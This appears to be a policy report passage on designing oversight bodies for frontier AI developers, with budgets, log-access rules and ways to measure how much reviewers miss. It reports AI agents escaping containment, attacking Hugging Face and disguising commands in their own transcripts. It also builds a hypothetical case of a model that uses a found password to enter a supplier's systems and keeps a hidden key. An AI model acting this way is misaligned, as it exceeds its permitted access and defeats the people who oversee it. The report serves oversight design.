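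Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, created in 2019, consists of appointed members who are not serving politicians, supported by professional staff. It can review national security work in any federal department, and the law entitles it to see almost everything except confidential Cabinet papers, but its recommendations are not binding. A review published in 2021 examined how the Communications Security Establishment, the country's electronic spy agency, gave other departments the names of Canadians that it had removed from its intelligence reports. The spy agency had approved 99 per cent of requests for names, but the reviewers judged that 28 per cent of the requests lacked a sufficient reason. The review agency has also complained that the spy agency was slow to answer and did not give it the direct access to files it wanted.

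The Netherlands divides intelligence oversight between two bodies. Since 2018 a three-member commission, the TIB, has checked ministers' permission for intrusive operations such as hacking before they begin. An operation cannot go ahead if the TIB finds the permission unlawful. At least two members must have been judges, so the third can be a technical expert. A separate review committee, the CTIVD, uses direct access to the agencies' systems to inspect operations, and its rulings on complaints are binding. In 2022, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, it ordered the agencies to destroy five large datasets they had kept unlawfully.

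The Dutch agencies argued that advance approval was too slow and rigid for operations against foreign hackers, who constantly change their methods. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, resigned in 2022 in protest at a bill to loosen the checks. The resulting law, which took effect in 2024, replaced some advance approval with supervision during an operation and let the CTIVD order an operation to stop. It also gave the agencies a right of appeal to the country's highest administrative court.

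| Body | Strongest power | Main weakness | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| British committee | Can question agencies about past operations | Ministers can withhold evidence and the prime minister can cut its reports | Small staff supplied by a department it oversees |
| Canadian agency | Legal right to nearly all records | Cannot order changes | Roughly C$20 million a year and fewer than 100 staff |
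| Dutch bodies | Can block an operation or order an agency to delete data | Dispute over how much to check in advance | Small specialist staffs |

These cases can't prove that one design works better, since the countries differ in much more than their review bodies, but the complaints are predictable. The British committee struggles where the law gives ministers a veto, and the Canadian agency had trouble getting files it was legally entitled to see. The Dutch bodies can stop intelligence operations, so their opponents couldn't simply ignore the findings and had to change the law. The Dutch arrangement is the closest to what AI oversight needs, because it gives a technical expert a vote on binding decisions. The Dutch dispute over speed would also recur, because AI developers would make much the same complaint about needing approval before each release.

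### Which causes apply to AI

Voters are more interested in AI than they ever were in intelligence. In exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, more than half of voters in the November 2026 midterms said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. A legislator can now win votes by talking about AI, an incentive that Zegart's intelligence overseers lacked in their own field.

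However, the poll question combines AI with data centres, and someone angry about an electricity bill may not care who reads a developer's monitoring logs. Voters are also likely to give more credit for a dramatic hearing or a new law than for a decade of patient inspection. Public interest therefore helps more with creating an oversight body than with keeping it working.

Intelligence oversight also suffered because too few organised groups took an interest in it. AI has plenty of think tanks and campaign groups to inform legislators, but its oversight may suffer because the best-funded interests are the companies under review. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports regulation. Senator Chris Van Hollen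 has complained that the Senate's procedures let bills languish when powerful companies oppose them (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*).

Disputes over committee jurisdiction are likely to hamper AI oversight much as they hampered intelligence oversight. AI affects trade, defence, policing, jobs and intelligence, so half a dozen committees in each chamber can claim a share of it.

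### The proposed Senate committee

In September 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Senate's leaders to create a select committee on AI at the start of the next Congress. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from his office, describes a panel with bipartisan leadership and subpoena power that would produce "actionable legislative recommendations". *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Senator Ben Ray Luján made a similar call that month.

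The idea gained attention after Democrats won the Senate in November, when Van Hollen challenged Chuck Schumer for the party's leadership. *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats were by then debating how to set limits on AI quickly. In a letter to both candidates on 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper suggested a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology, which would "complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee and stronger oversight by existing committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Schumer won the contest. He named his leadership team on 3 December (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*).

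A committee that only complements the others is easier to create, because no chair has to give anything up, but it is easier to ignore. The House's budget panel had the same problem. Subpoena power would make an AI committee much better at finding things out than that panel was, but other committees could still fail to act on its recommendations. The resolution creating it should therefore specify which bills go to it first and how long other committees may hold them. It should also give the committee a say over who runs the government's testing centre and what the centre may spend. These are reasonable requests, since the Senate has already given its intelligence committee some of these powers.

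A joint committee would save developers and agencies from answering the same questions in both chambers, and it could build expertise in one place. Opponents of a joint intelligence committee have argued that it would carry less weight in either chamber and lose the benefit of two separate inquiries. Its value would depend on whether it could send bills to the floor. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the only joint committee to have had this power.

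Hickenlooper's letter also presents the committee as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". That may persuade Democratic senators, but it gives a future Republican majority a reason to abolish the committee, as happened to the House panel. Gallego's proposal for bipartisan leadership is safer. The committee should also do most of its work in public. Hickok and Rotenberg criticise Schumer for conducting much of the Senate's work on AI in private in 2023. Members get little credit for work that voters cannot see, so meeting mainly in private would give them the same weak incentives as intelligence oversight does.

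### Writing rules that last

A legislature cannot fully bind its successors, but it can make a reform harder to undo or ignore. It should start by putting the reform in a statute. Either chamber of Congress can change its own rules with a single vote, but repealing a statute takes both chambers and usually the president. Statutes are harder to pass for the same reason, so a committee created by resolution may still be a sensible first step.

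The Senate's intelligence funding subcommittee never met because its creation depended on people who did not want it. A law should take effect even if such people do nothing. For example, if the responsible department has not issued rules on access within 180 days, the law might give evaluators the same access as a developer's own senior risk assessors until the department issues them. Developers would then press the department to finish the rules, whereas without this default they would gain from every delay.

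The overseen party should be able to object to a request for evidence but never to decide the objection. This must also apply to any exceptions, since the American intelligence director and British ministers both got their veto power from exceptions. A law could list the permitted grounds for refusal, send disputes to a judge with security clearance, and require the developer to hand over the evidence if the judge has not ruled within ten working days. If leaking evidence released this way could cause serious harm, the reviewer should read it on the developer's premises.

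An oversight body can lose ground even if its budget is never cut. Suppose it starts with $60 million a year and developers' spending grows by 40 per cent annually. After five years, developers would be spending more than five times as much, and a fixed budget would fund less than a fifth as much oversight per dollar of their spending. If the law automatically raised the body's budget at half that growth rate, or 20 per cent a year, it would reach about $149 million over the same period. Legislators could still cut the budget, but they would have to vote for the cut and defend it. The formula should also have a ceiling, because a body whose income rises with the industry benefits financially from the industry's growth.

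**Scheduled review.** Any law on AI will go out of date, so legislators should set a date for revising it. An expiry date can force them to act. In 2015 the legal basis for the bulk collection of Americans' phone records was about to lapse, which gave critics in Congress the leverage to end the programme. But if the expiry date applies to the overseer's powers, its opponents can end them just by blocking renewal. It is better to put the date on something developers want, such as protection from state laws or from some lawsuits, so that they have a reason to help renew the whole law. Reviewers should also consider whether the rules are too strict, as they did in the Netherlands, because a law that is never relaxed gives its opponents a good argument for repeal.

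The best opportunity for reform comes soon after a scandal or disaster and is brief. In 2004 the Senate had eleven weeks, which it used to make the easy changes, leaving the hardest one, control of money, to a subcommittee that never met. Advocates should have a complete text ready before the next AI incident and insist first on the clauses about money and enforcement, since disclosure duties are easier to add later. Preparing early also helps because a law written in the weeks after an incident tends to fit that incident too closely. One written after the Hugging Face breach might cover models that escape from tests but leave out managers who skip the tests. A draft prepared in advance and tested against several kinds of failure is less likely to have such gaps.

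## A worked design and how to test it

Legislators can test a draft law against past failures more easily if the draft describes a complete oversight body, including its headcount and budget. Suppose a country has three frontier developers and wants one body to review them all. The numbers below are illustrative, and another country could reasonably change most of them.

### The body on paper

| Feature | Choice | Reason | Argued in |
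|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Released, unreleased and internal models, and the developers' conduct | Models can do harm before release | Deciding what to check |
| Access | The same as each developer's senior risk assessors, with six reviewers inside each company | It grows as the company's own tools improve | Deciding what to check |
| Logs | A copy of network, computing and monitoring logs on the body's own servers, updated every three hours | A company can't edit or lose a copy it doesn't hold | Handling secrets |
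| Incident reports | Within 24 hours of suspecting that a model entered any system without permission | The company shouldn't decide what is serious enough to report | Combining routine inspection |
| Inspections | Scheduled by risk, with one in five chosen at random | Random checks reveal how much the alarms miss | Combining routine inspection |
| Questions | A standard written list before each review, and a list of unknowns in each report | Nobody has to risk looking ignorant | Getting overseers to ask |
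| Board | Five members, at least two of them engineers, each serving a single seven-year term | Nobody has to please whoever decides reappointments | Independence |
| Staff contracts | Permanent, with a move to a different developer every three years | The body keeps their knowledge and limits their ties | Recruiting |
| Funding | A levy fixed by statute and shared equally by the developers | No company can withhold a fee | Independence |
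| Publication | The body decides, the developer may propose cuts and an arbiter settles disputes | Embarrassment is no reason for a cut | Handling secrets |
| Powers | Queries, demands for records, corrective plans, restrictions, and emergency halts that a court reviews | There are steps between a letter and a shutdown | Turning findings into consequences |
| Start date | All access rights apply automatically if the government misses its deadline for detailed rules | Delay doesn't benefit the developers | Why reforms failed |

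The body also needs the right to choose its own questions. When three outside researchers examined the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and at first planned for only two days on its premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. To its credit, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, the second time to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. A statutory body should be able to investigate without an invitation. It should also be able to search training data for similar earlier incidents, a power METR wants investigators to have, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

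How often the body should inspect depends on how fast its results go out of date. Gomez, Buick and colleagues judge in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that assurance about a model goes out of date fastest, followed by assurance about the systems around it and then assurance about governance. The body could therefore test models at every major release, examine monitoring and access controls every quarter, and review decision-making once a year. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit's findings should lapse automatically when their key assumptions stop being true, for example when the company replaces the model.

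### Staff and budget

| Staff | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who test models | 28 | Nine work inside the companies and the rest run tests from outside |
| Security specialists and log analysts | 18 | Three developers produce far more records than a few people can check |
| Auditors and accident investigators | 14 | They know how organisations hide mistakes |
| Specialists in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks | 10 | They can tell whether a dangerous answer would work |
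| Computing staff | 8 | The body runs its own servers |
| Lawyers | 6 | Every demand and restriction must survive an appeal |
| Duty desk | 6 | Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five full-time staff, plus cover |
| Managers, editors and administrators | 10 | Engineers shouldn't spend their time on payroll |
| Total | 100 | |

The need for log analysts is easy to underestimate. The Hugging Face researchers had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". Gomez and colleagues think that ordinary IT and security auditing skills transfer well to checking the systems around a model, so auditors should be easier to recruit.

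The staff would cost $25 million a year, at an average of $250,000 each. Computing might cost another $15 million. METR estimates that its short investigation used about $400,000 of free credits for querying models, so twenty inquiries on that scale would cost $8 million, leaving $7 million for log servers and routine tests. Secure premises and travel could cost $9 million, outside experts and second reviewers $8 million, and tests of the body itself $3 million. The total is $60 million, or $20 million from each developer.

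A reasonable range is $50 million to $85 million. The body could save about $10 million by using fewer outside reviewers and less computing power. If pay had to average $350,000 and computing cost twice as much, the total would be $85 million.

Published budgets suggest that this range is about right. The American testing centre's $10 million is roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies about $80 million a year in Britain. The New York Times puts the British institute's government backing at £360 million but doesn't give the period, so the annual figure is uncertain. The Institute for Progress's estimates for the American centre ran from $26 million to $84 million. Neither the British institute nor the American centre has to enforce anything, but both deal with more than three developers.

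### An incident the company calls minor

The case below is based partly on a real incident. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and used it to reach an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI disclosed the incident five days later and judged it less severe than earlier ones, as 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports. OpenAI did pause training, and its judgement may have been fair, but it was assessing its own incident.

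Suppose one of the country's three developers is training an unreleased coding model. At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, the model finds a password in a shared folder and uses it to enter a supplier's file store. An alert goes off, the automatic stop fails, and an engineer ends the run at 4.30. The company classes the incident as minor because the files contained no customer data, and doesn't report it because its lawyers think the contract with the supplier permitted the access.

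| Day | What happens | What the body does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Tuesday) | At 5 a.m. the body's copy of the network log shows a connection to an unapproved address | The duty desk alerts an analyst, and reviewers inside the company question the engineer |
| 1 | The engineer confirms that the automatic stop failed | Sends a written query, makes the company warn the supplier, and orders a restriction |
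| 3 | The restriction takes effect for 30 days | Bars the model from any task with a network connection |
| 6 | The company replies that "no customer data was accessed and the run has ended" | Demands the records, because the reply leaves most of the questions unanswered |
| 16 | The records arrive | Confirms a failure and orders a corrective plan within ten days |
| 20 | The draft report is ready | Sends it to the company, which has ten working days to propose cuts |
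| 30 | The company says it has repaired the stop | Sets off a false alert to test it, and lifts the restriction if the run stops |
| 34 | The company's time for proposing cuts ends | Publishes everything the company hasn't challenged |
| 48 | The arbiter's deadline | Publishes any other passages that the arbiter allows |

The body therefore learns of the breach from its own logs, three hours after the breach began. On day 1 it asks the company what the model did before the engineer stopped it, why the stop failed, who chose the rating and whether anyone had suggested a different one. It also asks whether other models had seen the password, and whether the company knows of anything that would make its answers misleading.

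The reply on day 6 is true, but the logs show that the model also created a second key to the file store, which still works. The records also show that models had read the same password in 14 earlier runs without using it. An engineer rated the incident serious, and a manager later changed the rating to minor. The manager may have had a good reason, so the body should interview both of them before drawing a conclusion.

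The public report can include the date, the failed stop, both ratings and the 14 earlier runs. It should leave out the engineer's name, and it should not describe how the model got in until the supplier has fixed the weakness. If the other two developers have the same weakness, the body should warn them at once.

The body can't order an emergency halt here, because it has no reasonable grounds to expect severe harm. A restriction is enough while the company repairs the stop mechanism. The body needs a pass mark for the test on day 30. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, so a similar limit seems achievable. OpenAI's failed shutdown in September is a good reason to test such a mechanism instead of accepting a description of it.

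### The same case without independent logs

Suppose the body has everything in the design except its own copy of the logs. The company still classes the breach as minor and doesn't report it. Developers generally classify incidents themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes a procedure for safety incidents that includes steps for triage and for reporting to outsiders.

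The six reviewers inside the company are allowed to open the incident record, but it is one of 2,000 minor ones that quarter. If they read 100 at random, they have a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. The supplier may not notice the incident either. When Anthropic's models got out of test environments in 2026, two of the affected companies did not know until Anthropic told them, according to 千龙网.

On day 90 the supplier finds the unexplained key during a routine check and complains. The body sends the same query and gets the same narrow reply, but has nothing to compare it with. The company deletes detailed network logs after 60 days, so a demand for them comes a month too late. The model might already be close to release, since major releases come about every 110 days, according to an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues. The body still has its budget, its lawyers and its power to restrict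 a model, but for three months it had no reason to use them.

An honest company's records might also be wrong. During the Hugging Face breach, the agents researched ways to edit or delete their own transcripts. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The body's copy should therefore come from network equipment the model can't reach.

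Copies of the logs would help a thief map each developer's systems, although they need not include model weights. Monitoring them will also produce false alarms. If 29 of every 30 flagged connections are harmless, tired analysts will start to skim, so the body has to keep adjusting its filters and checking that they still catch real breaches.

### Why activity is a poor measure

The body's first annual report could truthfully list 60 inspections, 400 interviews and 25 publications without showing that the body had found anything important. Zegart found that House Intelligence held 23 hearings while Foreign Affairs held 104, and that gap was a useful sign of neglect. But once overseers know that someone is counting hearings, they can raise the count by holding more on easy subjects.

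Counting also misses the deterrent effect of a possible hearing. Zegart notes that some intelligence officials call this "the threat of the green felt table". If a developer fixed its monitoring because inspectors might come, the inspectors would have less to report.

An oversight body could run an experiment to detect some of its deterrent effect. At the start of a year, it could randomly choose half of the developers' internal teams and tell them to expect frequent inspections. At the end, it would inspect every team in the same way and compare the number of faults in the two groups. This would measure only the effect of expecting more inspections, not the effect of the body's existence, since every team knows it could be inspected. Teams might also copy one another's improvements, which would make the effect look smaller.

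### Better measures

**Days until the body learns of an incident.** The body should publish the median and longest delay, and split each delay into stages. According to documents described by Information Age, OpenAI took about 54 days to record the breach in the Medicare case and 29 more to email the Australian government, and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after that. Better monitoring would shorten the first stage, a reporting deadline the second, and a list of people to phone the third.

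An oversight body that relies on the developer for information can't learn of a breach before the developer does. OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

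This measure leaves out every incident that nobody has discovered, so a body that misses the hard-to-find ones may look fast. Finding an old breach will also make its average worse. The body should report old breaches separately, or its staff will have a reason not to look for them.

One measure of an oversight body's work is the share of its findings that the developer had not already disclosed. If 12 of its 30 findings in a year were new to outsiders, the share is 40 per cent. The body should also report how many of the 12 the developer knew about, because concealment and ignorance need different remedies. A low share could mean weak reviewers or a candid developer, so readers also need to see how much the developer disclosed voluntarily.

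Disputed findings should count separately until someone confirms them. In September the research organisation Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. According to TechSpot, OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. Counting such a report as a success immediately would reward hasty reporting, but ignoring it would let a developer lower the score by staying silent.

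**Recommendations carried out.** The body should count a recommendation as carried out only after retesting the fix, and should give serious recommendations more weight. A developer that has carried out 17 of 20 recommendations may have left out the only three that would delay a release. Reviewers can also raise the completion rate by recommending things the company already plans to do, so someone outside the body should occasionally judge whether the recommendations were demanding enough.

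### Planting faults

None of these measures shows how much the reviewers miss. The New York Times reports that the British institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, but that doesn't show what share of the gaps it found. To estimate that share, someone has to know in advance what there is to find, as Anthropic's researchers did when they trained a model with a hidden objective.

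An oversight body could have an independent group hide ten faults in copies of a developer's records and in isolated test systems. The faults could include a missing approval, a training run absent from the official list, and a switched-off monitor. The reviewers know such tests happen but not when. The group should also include clean files to count how often reviewers report a fault that isn't there. It must never weaken a live safeguard.

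If the reviewers find six of the ten, their detection rate is 60 per cent. Ten faults is a small sample, so the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95 per cent interval of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share found (0.6), n is the number planted (10) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from roughly 31 to 83 per cent. Finding 24 of 40 would narrow it to about 45 to 74 per cent, so the body should plant faults throughout the year and combine the results.

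Knowing which faults the reviewers missed may be more useful than knowing how many. Suppose they found all four faults in documents but only two of the six in logs. Six is too few to be sure, but the body would have good reason to look at its log analysis first. To find out whether the problem was poor access or weak skills, it could give half the reviewers deeper access in the next round and compare the two groups' scores. Goyal and colleagues did something similar with software, varying access, queries and computing power separately.

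The detection rate for planted faults is probably higher than the rate for real ones, because people plant faults they can imagine, while a new kind of model may fail in a way nobody has thought of. The body also shouldn't run its own test. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and a similar organisation could choose the faults.

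### Comparing two teams

The body can also estimate how many problems it misses without planting any. It can send two teams to examine the same system separately and count how many problems both find. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one team finds 12 problems and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's problems. If it also found half of all the problems, its 10 imply a total of 20:

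12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different problems, so about 4 remain unfound. This estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of about 19, with a 95 per cent range from 16, the number already found, to about 25.

The calculation assumes that one team finding a problem doesn't make the other team more or less likely to find it. Shared blind spots break that assumption and make the estimate too low. Suppose the system has 30 problems, and neither team can see 10 of them because both use the same tools. The teams could still find 12 and 10 problems, with 6 in common, and the formula would give a total of 20. That would imply 4 problems were left to find, when there were actually 14. The teams should therefore differ in training and tools as well as in employer.

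Dividing the work has the opposite effect. If one team mostly reads documents and the other mostly reads logs, they might both find only 2 of the same problems, and the formula would give a total of 60. Both teams therefore need to examine the same material. Someone from neither team should decide which findings match, since "the monitor was off" and "nobody reviewed the alerts" might describe the same problem.

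### Warning signs in an existing body

A legislator or journalist usually can't plant faults in a developer's records, but can ask an oversight body for the documents listed below. A new body may show one or two of these signs for innocent reasons. Several of them lasting more than a year would justify an outside inquiry.

| Warning sign | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| It learns of most incidents from the press or a developer's blog | The date it learned of each incident, and from whom |
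| Developers decide which incidents it sees | The number of "minor" incidents it checked, and how many ratings it changed |
| Every inspection follows a complaint or a product launch | A list of last year's inspections and the reason for each |
| A developer runs the computers that hold its evidence | The contract for those computers, including who may search them |
| Its reports never admit that anything is unknown | The unanswered questions from its last five reviews |
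| Most of its findings repeat what developers had already disclosed | Each finding, with the date of any earlier disclosure |
| The same recommendation returns every year without a penalty | A list of overdue recommendations and the reasons for not escalating them |
| No developer has ever challenged a finding | The cuts that developers proposed and what happened to them |
| An acting head has been in charge for more than six months | The date the vacancy opened and the progress of the search |
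| Technical staff leave about as soon as they have learned the job | Length of service by skill, and where leavers went |
| It judges its success by meetings held and reports published | The targets its managers have to meet |
| It has never measured what it misses | Its latest detection rate, and who planted the faults |
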